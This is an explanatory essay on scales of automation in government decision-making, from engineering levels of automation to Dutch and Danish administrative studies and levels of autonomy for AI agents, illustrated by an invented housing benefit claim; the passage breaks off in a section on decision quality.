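# Levels of automation in government decision-making, and the trade-off between human control and efficiency

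## What does it mean to automate a government decision by degrees?

Governments decide very many individual cases, such as whether a tenant gets help with the rent, how much tax a shop owes, or whether a student may enter the country. In some offices an official does all the work on a case, and in others software does all of it, but most arrangements divide the work between them. A level of automation is a grade on a scale that describes this division.

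An administrative decision is a binding decision by a public body about a particular person or firm, such as granting a benefit or assessing a tax bill. Passing a housing statute is not an administrative decision, because a statute applies to everybody. The official is the public employee who handles or decides the case, whatever their job title. Discretion is the room the law leaves that official to use judgement. An official has no discretion under a rule that stops a benefit above a fixed amount of savings, but has a good deal under a rule that allows extra help in cases of "exceptional hardship", because the official has to decide what counts as exceptional.

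Governments automate mainly to handle large volumes of cases. Software can process a week's claims overnight, apply the same test to every claim, and handle each additional case at little cost, though an office's actual savings have to be measured. The reasons for keeping a person in control concern the cases that go wrong. An official can notice that someone's circumstances don't fit the form, and can correct a false entry before it leaves a family unable to pay rent. Claimants and courts can also hold an official accountable for the result, which they can't usefully do with a program.

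*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants, defines an AI system partly as one that "either assists or replaces" human judgement. Its public-sector examples range from software that classes children as "at risk" to inform a decision about the safety of a home, to a conversational system that may handle a licence approval outright.

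### One claim, six steps

In an invented but ordinary case, a tenant claims housing benefit, a payment towards rent for people on low incomes. She works part-time in a supermarket, and last month she earned more than usual because she covered a colleague's shifts. The rules differ between countries, but a claim typically passes through six steps, and an office can automate any of them without automating the others.

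1. **Application.** The tenant fills in a paper form and an official types it up, or a web form takes her answers and rejects blank fields.
2. **Data gathering.** An official writes to her employer and landlord, or software fetches her wages from the tax authority's records.
3. **Checking the conditions.** An official compares her income, savings and rent with the limits in the scheme, or a program does.
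4. **Decision.** Someone or something grants the benefit at a certain amount, or refuses it.
5. **Notice.** The tenant receives the result with reasons, in a letter that an official wrote or a template produced.
6. **Appeal.** She objects that the extra shifts were a one-off, and an official looks again. Software can assemble the file for that official, or decide the appeal too.

It isn't always obvious which of two offices has automated a decision more. One might use software to fetch the records and leave the decision to an official. The other might have an official interview a tenant and type her answers into a program that makes the decision.

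When a machine takes over one step, the rest of the work also changes. *Impacts of machine learning on work* illustrates this with computer support staff. Even if a program could answer users' questions, someone would still have to notice the fault, collect the information the program needs, explain the diagnosis and carry out the repair. In the housing office, an official who no longer decides claims may still spend the day explaining decisions to tenants without having made them.

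Later steps also depend on earlier ones. If the software mistakes last month's wage for the tenant's normal income, every later step can run correctly and still lead to a wrong refusal. An official with the final say sees an income above the limit and a matching recommendation to refuse. To catch the mistake, she would have to repeat the automated work by checking the wage records herself.

### Written rules and learned patterns

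Two kinds of software can do this work. A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote down, such as reducing a benefit by a set fraction of any income above a threshold. A learned system uses machine learning to find patterns in past cases. As an example of the data behind such a system, Leslie and colleagues describe emails labelled "spam" or "not spam", which a team may collect to build a spam filter. A benefits office could do the same with old claims labelled "fraudulent" or "honest", and the resulting model would score each new claim by how closely it resembles the old ones.

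The difference between rule-based and learned systems matters because people affected by a decision need to be able to foresee it. With a rule-based system, an adviser can read the rule and tell a tenant what will happen before she applies. If the programmers typed the wrong income limit, everyone whose income falls between that limit and the correct one gets a wrong answer, and an auditor can trace the errors to one line of code. A learned system may have no such line, and its errors affect claims that are similar in ways nobody wrote down. Retraining it on newer cases can also change the score of an identical claim, and it may learn the biases of the officials who labelled its training cases.

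The contrast between rule-based systems and learned models has limits. Thousands of interacting rules can produce results that the people who wrote them didn't expect, and a learned model that nobody retrains will usually give the same claim the same score each time. But the learned model's score generally comes without a reason stated in terms of the law.

Offices can combine the two, and the learned model may affect how a case is handled without granting or refusing anything. One use Leslie and colleagues list is sorting visa, residence and citizenship applications into low, medium and high risk of fraud, to set how closely officials examine each one. A person may still decide the result. This is close to "routing", which means sending some cases to full automation and others to an official by a stated rule.

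### The ten levels

Graded scales of automation came from engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, work that could not be fully automated at the time. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to get some of the benefits of autonomy without needing a machine that could do everything.

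Their original table ran to three pages. Most people cite the condensed list from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table below paraphrases that list and applies each level to the decision step of the tenant's claim, assuming the software favours refusal.

| Level | What the computer does | The tenant's claim |
|---|---|---|
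| 1 | Gives no help | The official decides from a paper file |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists full grant, part grant, request for evidence, refusal |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few | The screen lists part grant and refusal |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen proposes refusal, and the official chooses |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once a person approves | The official clicks "approve" and the refusal goes out |
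| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes within a set time | The refusal goes out on Friday unless the official stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The refusal goes out and appears on the official's daily list |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person who asks | The official learns of the refusal only by looking up the claim |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person if its program so determines | The official hears only of refusals that the software flags |
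| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to any person | The refusal goes out and no official hears of it |

Some steps between levels matter more than others. Going from level 4 to level 5 changes little more than who sends the letter. Going from level 5 to level 6 means that the tenant loses her benefit if the official does nothing, whereas at level 5 the claim would wait. From level 7 upwards, the computer makes the decision in the same way at every level, and the levels differ only in what an official finds out afterwards.

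The condensed list also differs from the original in how it describes particular levels. At the lowest levels of the 1978 scale, according to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), a person does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. At level 1 of the later list, the computer gives no help. At level 6 of the original, in the excerpt that Johnson and colleagues reproduce, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The later list allows only a restricted time, so an official with four hundred claims in the queue could have a veto in name only.

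Johnson and colleagues have deeper objections. Sheridan and Verplank titled their table as one for "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams. The order of the levels is also doubtful. Whoever fetches the options may have more power than whoever chooses among them, if the fetcher can filter the options and the chooser has no other way to learn what they are. At level 3 in the table, the software has already dropped the full grant, so an official who relies on the screen will never consider it.

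Sheridan himself was later surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels, and others have wanted to drop such scales altogether. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* (Ruscio, Metge and colleagues, 2024) defends them from the viewpoint of Airbus engineers, on the grounds that whoever designs a system still has to set down what the person does, what the machine does and how each depends on the other. That seems right for public offices too, where a court may want to know who decided, though the record of who does what has to cover more than one step.

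### Four functions, graded separately

The model of Parasuraman and colleagues divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) explains the four functions as a parallel to how people process information, which is by sensing, perceiving, deciding and responding, with each stage dependent on the one before.

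The tenant's claim fits the model fairly well. The application and data gathering are acquisition, checking the conditions is analysis, the decision is selection, and the notice and payment are implementation. An appeal starts the sequence again with new information. The model also distinguishes the two offices that were hard to rank earlier. The office with automatic records and a deciding official automates acquisition heavily and selection little, while the office with the interview does the reverse.

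Ruscio and colleagues use the same four functions in their own framework, with six levels for each, from 0 (no support) to 5 (fully automated). Their worked example, a tool that helps air traffic controllers put arriving aircraft in order, has no single level. They grade it 3 for acquiring information, 5 for analysis, 2 for selecting a decision and 0 for implementation, because the controller still gives the pilots their instructions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes another mixed system, which carries out a user's chosen action at level 10 of the older scale and then only suggests an insight, at level 4.

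One practical reason to keep the functions apart is that unreliable automation may do more harm in some than in others. Akash and colleagues cite earlier research in which automated acquisition and analysis of information improved on unaided human performance even when reliability was as low as 70 percent. They argue that unreliability matters more in automated decisions and actions, because the person must either comply or not, and someone who trusts the machine too much will follow it into a mistake. The 70 percent figure doesn't come from government work and shouldn't be used as a standard for benefit claims. The same difference is still plausible in government, as long as the official can see the underlying records and has time to read them.

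The model fits less well where the law leaves no discretion. If the scheme sets the tenant's entitlement by a formula, whoever checks the conditions has in effect decided the claim. An office can report that officials make every decision (level 5 or below for selection) even when they only confirm a sum.

### In, on and out of the loop

Automation can also be described more simply by the person's role in the "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on the case. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the system decides and acts without human involvement in that case.

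These positions match a five-level scale by Endsley and Kiris from 1995, which Gawron (2019) summarises in *Automation in Aviation*. At the first level the person decides alone, at the second the person decides with suggestions from the system, and at the third the system decides but the person must concur. All three keep the human in the loop. At the fourth level the human can only veto, which is "on the loop", and at the fifth the human does nothing. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) describes a similar scale for data analysis. As automation increases, the person goes from approving actions before execution, to being able to intervene at any time during it, to being "not in the loop".

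On the ten-level scale, the official is in the loop at levels 1 to 5 and on the loop at level 6. Level 7 is harder to classify. A data scientist who learns what the system is doing can stop it partway through, but a refusal letter is already a decision once it is sent, and the tenant may miss a rent payment before anyone reverses it. For administrative decisions, it is safer to count level 7 as full automation, meaning that a system makes and issues the decision with no official involved in that case, even though people wrote the rules and may hear an appeal.

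The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes posts that combine "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". An official on the loop who watches a stream of automatic refusals, nearly all of them correct, holds such a post.

All these scales run along a single line. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) thinks this is a mistake because it implies that more automation always means less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and argues that good design can achieve plenty of both, as with a camera that does much of the work while its user still feels in charge of the picture. He reserves full computer control for things like airbags and pacemakers, where a person has no time to intervene. In legal and financial matters, he notes, people may have time to reflect on a recommendation or ask a colleague.

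Housing benefit belongs with the latter. No tenant needs an answer within milliseconds, so an office that takes its officials out of the loop does so to save their time. Shneiderman's point holds for claims that an official opens. Software could show her twelve months of the tenant's wages, mark the unusual one and let her change the income figure, which would give her more control than she had with a paper file. The point doesn't help with claims that nobody opens. An official would need minutes to read each one, so the trade-off between control and efficiency remains for those claims.

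## How have automation scales been adapted to government decisions?

Engineers designed the ten-level scale and the four-function model for people who operate machines. A benefits office, by contrast, puts thousands of cases through the same procedure, and each case ends in a decision that binds someone. Researchers in public administration have therefore developed their own scales for this kind of work. These scales mostly concern who has the power to decide, which can be hard to establish.

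### From street level to system level

An influential early scale, from *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), grades whole organisations. The paper describes how computers changed the administration of student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. It starts from Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over what those citizens get.

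In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide cases, and computers at most keep records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through a screen with fixed templates and decision trees, and the software assesses the case. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles an ordinary case. The remaining staff design the systems, manage output, or deal with questions and objections.

The student grants office went through all three stages. Its officials originally judged each student's talent and need for themselves. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and at one time they gave girls smaller grants because they assumed girls could make their own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that car owners could pay for their own studies.

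Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print officials' decisions. According to Bovens and Zouridis, automation then spread to earlier steps in the process, because an office that automates one step has to standardise the steps before it. A standard letter requires standard categories of outcome, which require a standard assessment, which requires the same information about everybody. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed.

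In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in detail. From then on clerks typed in the students' forms, and the computer made the decision and printed it. A person considered the application only if the student objected. After another reorganisation around 1996 the clerks began to disappear too, as students entered their own data and the agency connected its computers to those of the tax authority and other bodies.

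Traffic fines in the Netherlands changed faster. Speeding fell under criminal law until 1990, and a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each take the circumstances into account. That year the country moved these offences into administrative law and introduced a large computer system to process them. Cameras photographed the number plate, police staff entered the data, and the collection agency's computers sent out a fixed fine that nobody had assessed. Under the new law, a prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine if a traffic sign was missing.

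Bovens and Zouridis class both the grants office after 1986 and the fines agency as screen-level bureaucracies, the middle stage, although computers already made the decisions alone in both. Their summary table describes human interference with individual cases at this stage as "partial", but much of it was typing. At the system level, the typing disappeared too and agencies linked their computers. The stages therefore describe how an organisation works, and the same fully automated decision can occur at either the screen level or the system level.

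Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large "decision-making factories" that apply a legal framework to thousands of cases. They leave open whether the same would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. Their most useful point is that discretion moves from officials to the people who design the system, because somebody has to turn a vague term in a statute into a definition that a computer can apply. The student grants software, for instance, contained an interpretation of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court did not accept. A misreading in the software can affect every student it applies to, rather than only the cases handled by one official.

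### Chains of agencies

Eighteen years later, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) returned to the three stages in *Automated Discretion*. They kept the idea of the system-level bureaucracy but found that the systems now ran across several organisations.

When a Dutch municipality registers a birth, the data go automatically to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays child benefit. The bank's computer prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the computer made 77 percent of the decisions on these applications. Officials made the rest, because the software had flagged possible fraud or because the case was international and data were missing. The result then goes to another agency, whose computers start processing a means-tested supplement. Computers also decide about 90 percent of some 11 million income tax returns a year, and the income figure from each return enters a national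 database that other agencies use.

A housing official may carefully decide every tenant's benefit claim, yet the figure that settles a claim may come from a fully automated process at the tax authority. A grade for the housing office alone would miss this. Mistakes are also hard to remove when agencies rely on each other's data. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, an agency that withdrew a decision sometimes could not delete the corresponding code from the data and could only add a note that the code was wrong.

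Discretion had also spread to more kinds of specialist. At the fines agency, a small group of developers in a separate building proposed changes to the software, which managers then approved. At the tax authority, data analysts searched for patterns that might indicate fraud. Dutch tax officials still had discretion over small and medium-sized businesses, but an algorithm chose which of those businesses they saw.

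None of this requires advanced technology. Zouridis and colleagues quote Jon Bing's 2005 description of Norwegian housing aid, a benefit much like the tenant's. He called it a fully automated legal decision of a "trivial type" and added that nobody would describe "this very conventional system" as artificial intelligence.

Some of the research that Zouridis and colleagues review is more cautious about the loss of discretion. Jorna and Wagenaar concluded in 2007 that discretion in such agencies was concealed rather than moved. Officials can also still skew the data they enter to get the result they want. Zouridis and colleagues nevertheless expect discretion over individual cases to disappear eventually, though not everywhere at the same speed.

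### Six ways to share a decision

Røhl (2022), in *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, disagrees with that forecast. He expects officials and software to keep sharing decisions for a long time, for technical, organisational, political and ethical reasons. Røhl, who also publishes as Roehl, wrote this doctoral thesis while attached to KOMBIT, a publicly owned Danish IT company. He noticed that most studies sorted systems into no, partial and full automation, and said little about the differences between partially automated systems. He divides these systems into three groups and adds a further distinction at the top of the scale.

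The resulting types grade decision authority, meaning the accepted right to decide a matter.

| Type | What the software does | Who holds decision authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Minimal automation | Gives simple support, such as word processing | The official | An official reads the tenant's papers and types a letter |
| B. Acquisition and presentation of data | Collects and displays some or all of the facts | Official and software share it | Complex claims for Norwegian child benefit, which officials assess with data from government databases |
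| C. Suggested procedural steps | Collects facts and suggests what to do next | Official and software share it | DUBU, a Danish system that leads officials through the assessment of a vulnerable child |
| D. Supported decisions | Collects facts and suggests one decision or a few | Official and software share it | US disability benefits, where software picks out "easy grants" for an official to approve |
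| E. Automated decisions | Decides by fixed and explicit rules | The software | Ordinary claims for Norwegian child benefit, which software decides from data on newborns |
| F. Autonomous decisions | Decides by learned patterns that can change and that nobody has spelled out | The software | No clear case; Røhl marks an Australian debt-recovery system as a possible one |

Røhl separates types C and D because many of an authority's legal duties, including the duty to give reasons, arise with the final decision. DUBU is type C because it gives officials the steps for assessing a child's needs but doesn't suggest what should happen to the child, while the American software is type D because it does suggest an outcome. In the housing office, a prompt to ask for a letter from the tenant's employer would be type C, and a prompt to refuse her claim would be type D.

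Types E and F differ in how the software gets from the facts to the result. A model that learned its patterns from old cases can still belong in E if people examine those patterns and make them explicit before anyone uses it. Type F is hard to reconcile with the duty to give reasons, and Røhl leaves open whether it will ever become common.

Røhl's most useful decision was to grade how people use the software, regardless of how it was designed to be used. If officials approve every suggestion without assessing the case, their office belongs in type E, even though the software requires a click and its manual describes type D. A heavy caseload may be enough to cause this. Such a grade is more useful to a tenant than one copied from a technical specification, but it is harder to establish. An inspector would have to watch officials at work, and Røhl accepts that the answer may vary between individuals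 and over time.

The evidence behind the types is modest. Røhl built them from a literature search and other researchers' case studies, and he describes his ten examples as approximate. He presents the types as ideal types in Max Weber's sense, deliberately clear-cut descriptions that real systems are unlikely to match in detail.

### Real systems are mixtures

Of those ten examples, Røhl marks only DUBU as resembling a single type. The Swedish system for driving licences is more typical because it combines several. According to a 2018 study that he cites, officials handle 5 percent of cases manually and 41 percent with help from the software, which decides the other 54 percent alone. If the software's initial answer is a rejection, the case goes to an official. The level of automation in a case therefore depends partly on that answer, and an average level for the whole system would not describe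 any individual case.

Røhl picks out the combination of C and E as particularly common, although by his own marking E occurs with B at least as often. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, found C with E in three of the four areas of Danish administration that they studied:

| Danish policy area | Decisions a year (approximate) | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Illness benefits | 40,000 | C and E |
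| Agricultural subsidies | 37,000 | C and E |
| Property valuation | 1,700,000 | C and E |
| Work retention | 120,000 | C only |

In the three mixed areas, software decides 70 to 80 percent of cases alone. When a case needs discretion or lacks essential data, the software passes it to an official and suggests next steps. The systems for illness benefits and property valuation were still being implemented, so those shares may not have settled. In work retention, which concerns people's return to work after long-term illness, officials handle every case and speak or write to the people concerned fairly often. Work retention has about three times as many decisions as illness benefits but less automation, so volume alone doesn't explain the level of automation.

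Even the share of fully automated decisions depends on what one counts. Røhl cites a Swedish National Audit Office estimate that 13 national agencies made 137 million automated decisions in 2019, of which 121 million were fully automated. Those decisions belonged to 112 kinds of process. A few very large and simple schemes could account for most of the total, and the estimate excludes decisions that officials made without automation.

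Røhl's types leave out one familiar arrangement, in which an official "on the loop" has a limited time to veto the system's decision. He found no case of it in the literature, though a footnote says more cautiously that such cases seem to be very few or non-existent. His search can't rule them out, but their absence is plausible because a veto period is useful where a process has to keep moving, and a benefit claim can wait in a queue. The Australian debt-recovery system did have a time limit, but it applied to the citizen. If she failed to disprove the debt in time, the software began to recover it.

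### Where language models fit

A language model is software that produces text, and an office might use one to summarise a file or draft a letter. On Røhl's scale, a summary is type B, because the software presents facts and the official does the rest. This low grade can mislead, as in the tenant's claim. Suppose her forty-page file includes a note from her employer saying that the extra shifts were a one-off. If the summary gives last month's wage but omits the note, an official who relies on it will probably refuse the claim. The software would have made no suggestion, and the office could truthfully report that an official made the decision.

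Under Røhl's rule about actual practice, an office moves up to type E when officials follow suggested decisions without assessing the case. The rule is hard to apply to an official who carefully reads a bad summary, because she is assessing the case as she knows it.

Drafting is harder to place because the official may press the same button whether or not she has already decided. If she has decided and wants the model to improve her wording, the model does little more than the word processor in type A. If the model writes a refusal before she has decided, it has suggested a decision, which is type D.

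A language model that decided claims by itself would fall between the top two types. It would be static, like type E, if its developers kept it unchanged for a year, but it would be more like type F in having no explicit rules that an official could read. Røhl's discussion of models too complex for people to assess fully suggests that he would choose F.

### Agents and the role left to the user

An AI agent combines one or more models with the ability to act, for example by opening a record or sending a message. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role that remains for the user. Their own example is an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI. With the official as the user, the five levels would look roughly like this in the housing office:

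1. Operator. The official runs the claim and calls on the agent for single jobs, such as finding a wage record.
2. Collaborator. The official and the agent share the work, and she can edit its part or take over at any time.
3. Consultant. The agent takes the lead and asks for her views. She can request changes, but she may be unable to take over or edit its work directly.
4. Approver. The agent works through the claim and stops only when it gets stuck or needs her signature for a consequential action, such as a refusal.
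5. Observer. The agent completes the claim and sends the result. She can read its log, and her only control is an emergency switch that stops all its activity.

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability. A very capable agent can be designed to ask for approval before every action, and a simple one can run unattended on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. A public office that buys a more powerful model therefore doesn't have to give it more autonomy.

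They see a risk of "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4, and they note that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. In the tenant's claim, for example, recording last month's wage as her normal income looks like clerical work, so an agent might do it without asking. By the time it requests a signature for the refusal, it has already settled the income figure on which the refusal depends.

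The term "user" is also hard to apply to government decisions. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In their research example, the person who requests the report also suffers if it is bad. In the housing office, the official uses the agent, but the tenant lives with the result. If the tenant applies through an agent on the office's website, she becomes the user, and the level no longer describes what any official does.

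Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body should certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To help find that level, a tester would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If it reached a required success rate, it would count as level 5. Otherwise, the tester would add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passed. This procedure measures the agent's design and its competence together. An agent that ran unsupervised and got many claims wrong would not qualify for level 5, even though it would most need a warning label.

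Other scales use similar words for different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scale with a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, which grades the role of the AI. On the Morris scale, "consultant" is level 2 and describes an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it is level 3 and describes a person whom the agent consults while taking the initiative itself. A supplier who offered a ministry a "consultant-level" agent could mean either. *Defining AI Agents* also lists over-reliance as a risk at level 1 of the Morris scale, which supports the worry about summaries.

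### The same claim on four scales

The table below gives grades for seven versions of the tenant's housing office. Some grades are matters of judgement, since nobody designed these scales for this office. The ten-level column covers only the decision step, and in the last column the user is the official.

| How the office handles the claim | Ten levels | Bovens and Zouridis | Røhl | Feng and colleagues |
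|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official decides from a paper file | 1 | Street-level | A | No agent |
| Software fetches and summarises the records, and an official decides | 1 | Street-level, with data links typical of the system level | B | 1, operator |
| Software suggests asking the employer for a letter | 1 | Screen-level | C | 1, operator |
| Software prepares a refusal, and it goes out once an official approves | 5 | Screen-level | D, or E if she approves without assessing | 4, approver |
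| The refusal goes out on Friday unless an official stops it | 6 | Screen-level | No type | Between 4 and 5 |
| A clerk types in the form, and software decides and sends the letter | 7 to 10 | Screen-level | Closest to E | 5, observer |
| The tenant applies online, and software decides and sends the letter | 7 to 10 | System-level | E | 5, observer |

The scales differ most in how they grade the refusal that waits for approval. It is halfway up the ten-level scale and one step from the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, while Røhl counts it as shared authority, though the click to approve it is the same in each case. A rule that allowed "medium automation" would therefore mean little unless it named the scale.

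Bovens and Zouridis would put the clerk's office in their middle stage, screen-level bureaucracy, where they also put the post-1986 grants office. Røhl's comparison of earlier scales places that stage beside partial automation with a human in the loop. That doesn't fit the grants office, where no official had any part in the decision, so reading "screen-level" as "an official decides" overstates the human role.

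The scales also differ in where they are most detailed. The ten-level scale has four levels for what an official learns after the computer has acted, and Røhl's type E covers all four. Røhl distinguishes between fetching records and suggesting a procedural step, but the ten-level scale puts the decision step at level 1 in both cases. An office needs the ten-level scale's distinctions if it is concerned about refusals going unnoticed, and Røhl's if it is concerned about how software steers its officials.

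### Is a single line enough?

Critics of one-dimensional scales object that a single grade does not show which step the machine performs. Røhl's types are open to this objection because they treat different kinds of work as successive levels: collecting facts, then procedure, then choosing a decision. He treats the four-function model similarly in his overview of earlier scales, noting in a footnote that he combined its two dimensions, function and level, into one.

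A scale with a single sequence of levels fits poorly when the work runs in a different order. In the Swedish system for repaying student loans, an official completes the difficult parts of a complex case, and the software then uses those answers to make the final decision. Røhl marks this system as B, C and E. The letters show that people and software both take part, but not that the official's judgement comes before the software's decision. In Denmark, too, a case can return to the software after an official has completed the step it suggested.

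Agricultural subsidies raise a related difficulty. Roehl and Crompvoets report that the Danish system's techniques include image recognition, explicit rules and unsupervised machine learning, which finds patterns without labelled examples. Røhl associates unsupervised learning with type F, yet Roehl and Crompvoets describe the system's decisions as fully automated rather than autonomous. Perhaps the learned parts only interpret images and the rules decide. A farmer who wanted to challenge a decision would need to know which part had gone wrong, and she couldn't learn that from the grade.

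Røhl replies that he never expected one letter to describe a whole system. The types are meant to name the parts of a mixed system, and managers can use them to choose a target, plan tests and notice when practice has drifted from the design. This answers the objection when different cases take different routes, as with Swedish driving licences. It works less well when an official and software alternate within one case, because a set of letters does not show the order in which they act.

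A more practical defence is that regulators can use a simple scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It cites the levels of driving automation as evidence that such scales can be a basis for regulation and industry practice. The comparison is partly convincing, since a law that caps automation at type D is easier to write and enforce than one that sets a separate limit for every function. But it is limited because a car usually has one driver at a time, while a Dutch income figure may pass through several agencies before it affects anybody's benefit.

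Shneiderman objects that human control and automation can increase together, which would rule out a single scale running from one to the other. Feng and colleagues partly support him by separating an agent's ability from its autonomy. Røhl accepts that work on human-centred AI may require new types, but he would add them within the existing scope of his scale, which keeps it a single scale.

Røhl could give a better reply, which is that his scale measures authority, while Shneiderman is concerned with control. The official and the software can't both gain authority over the same refusal, because it either takes effect without her or waits for her. Her control over the work can grow without this trade-off, since better software can let her see and change more. Two housing offices can both be type D even if only one lets its officials see the wage history and correct the income figure.

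## Which parts of a decision suit automation?

The scales describe how an office has divided the work on a case, but an office planning a system needs to know which parts to give to the software. German public bodies have more than 5,700 kinds of service to consider, according to a count that Etscheid (2018) cites in *Automatisierungspotenziale in der Verwaltung* (roughly, "The potential for automation in public administration").

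The usual criterion is discretion. Software can apply the law where it leaves no room for judgement, and an official should decide elsewhere. German law contains a version of this test for full automation. Etscheid considers the test insufficient because some procedures without discretion are poor candidates for automation, and engineers can automate some procedures with discretion with more effort.

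### Taking a procedure apart

Etscheid breaks a procedure into steps and asks which of them software could take over. His later paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration* (2019), builds a framework on this idea. In partial automation, software does some of the steps, and an official checks the results, combines them and stays responsible for the whole procedure. In full automation, software does every step and coordinates them, though a clerk may still enter the data from a handwritten form.

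This coordination makes full automation harder than automating each step separately. If two records give different wages for the tenant, an official assembling the file can phone the employer. Software needs a rule for such conflicts, so someone has to anticipate them.

Etscheid sorts tasks by how fully people can describe them and how much they vary between cases, two measures taken from organisation theory. Specialist tasks may require a lot of expert knowledge, but they vary little, so a task that is hard for people may still suit software. Pension calculations take expertise, for example, but German pension software has done them for many years. Generalist tasks draw on several fields and sources, and officials more often have to treat each case individually. Some work consists of finding out what the problem is, and people can hardly describe such work in advance.

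The table below applies the method to the tenant's claim, with two of the six original steps split into smaller ones. The grades are illustrative.

| Step | Work in the tenant's claim | Varies between cases? | What suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Record her address, rent and household | Little | Full automation with a web form |
| Data gathering | Fetch her wages and savings | Little, if registers hold them | Full automation, or partial if someone must ask the landlord |
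| Conditions: savings | Compare a balance with a limit | Little | Full automation |
| Conditions: income | Judge whether last month was typical | A lot | Partial: software marks the unusual month |
| Decision: amount | Apply the formula to the agreed facts | Little | Full automation |
| Decision: hardship | Judge whether she needs extra help | A lot | Partial: software lists relevant facts |
| Notice | State the result and the reasons | Some | Full automation if the reasons follow from fixed rules |
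| Appeal | Consider her objection | A lot | Partial: software assembles the file |

Checking the conditions involves comparing two numbers and judging what is normal for this tenant. An office that treated these as a single step would either keep officials doing arithmetic or leave the judgement to software, perhaps without realising that a judgement was needed.

Grading steps separately also has a weakness, since one misjudged income figure can make later results wrong even if the software carries out those steps correctly. The office can reduce this risk with a routing rule, such as sending a claim to an official whenever last month's wage is more than a fifth above the yearly average. But such a rule only catches the kinds of mistake that somebody foresaw.

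### When an official should stay involved

Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021), in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, start from the legal duties of public bodies, such as equal treatment and accountability. They describe four conditions that call for more human control:

- The decision has many inputs, and some are unstructured or unknown in advance. The tenant's employer might explain the extra shifts in a letter, which doesn't fit any field on the form.
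- The software learned its rules from past cases that lack some of these facts. If the office's old records contain only monthly wages, a model trained on them can't learn that one-off shifts matter.
- It is unclear which law applies. The tenant may also be a part-time student, and student support may already cover some of her rent.
- The decision has to balance competing values, rights or interests. If the office has overpaid her, it has to weigh the recovery of public money against her ability to pay next month's rent.

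Under these conditions, they argue, software should only make recommendations, or a person should at least be in the loop. They also want some human control over the data and over models that keep learning. In an example they take from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, a public body found more errors in tax declarations from people with recently issued national identification numbers, nearly all of whom were immigrants. A model could learn to use those numbers to flag immigrants as suspicious, even without data on their nationality.

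In another of the agency's examples, a public body tested an AI tool that processed housing benefit applications and supported staff in their decisions. The public body ended the project because the legislation changed so often that the tool couldn't estimate applicants' income in advance. A step can be well described and similar from case to case but still be a poor candidate for automation if its rules change too often. This is a bigger problem for learned systems, which need past cases decided under the current rules, than for a program in which someone can change a threshold.

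Mitrou and colleagues conclude that full automation seems acceptable only if there is little or no discretion and nobody can reasonably expect negative effects on individuals or groups. Read literally, the second condition would let software grant benefits but never refuse them, because even a correct refusal has a negative effect on the tenant. The Swedish driving-licence system works in much the same way, passing its initial rejections to officials. Parycek, Schmid and Novak (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Automation in Administrative Procedures*, mention a similar safeguard for learned systems, which would issue only favourable decisions automatically.

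Automatic grants can also do harm, because a tenant who receives too much may have to repay the money after she has spent it. A more workable reading is that the office should consider how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, which impact scores try to measure. Mitrou and colleagues based the conditions on legal analysis and earlier research, and did not test whether offices that follow them make better decisions.

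### Quality as a criterion

An office also has to ask whether automation makes its decisions better or worse. A good decision is accurate, meaning it applies the law correctly to the true facts, and consistent with decisions in similar cases. It also takes account of anything unusual in the situation of the person affected, and comes with reasons they can understand and challenge.

Consistency and accuracy can conflict. A program that always uses last month's wage is consistent, but it is wrong about people who worked unusual hours that month. An official who listens to a tenant may decide her claim correctly, while a colleague refuses someone in the same situation.

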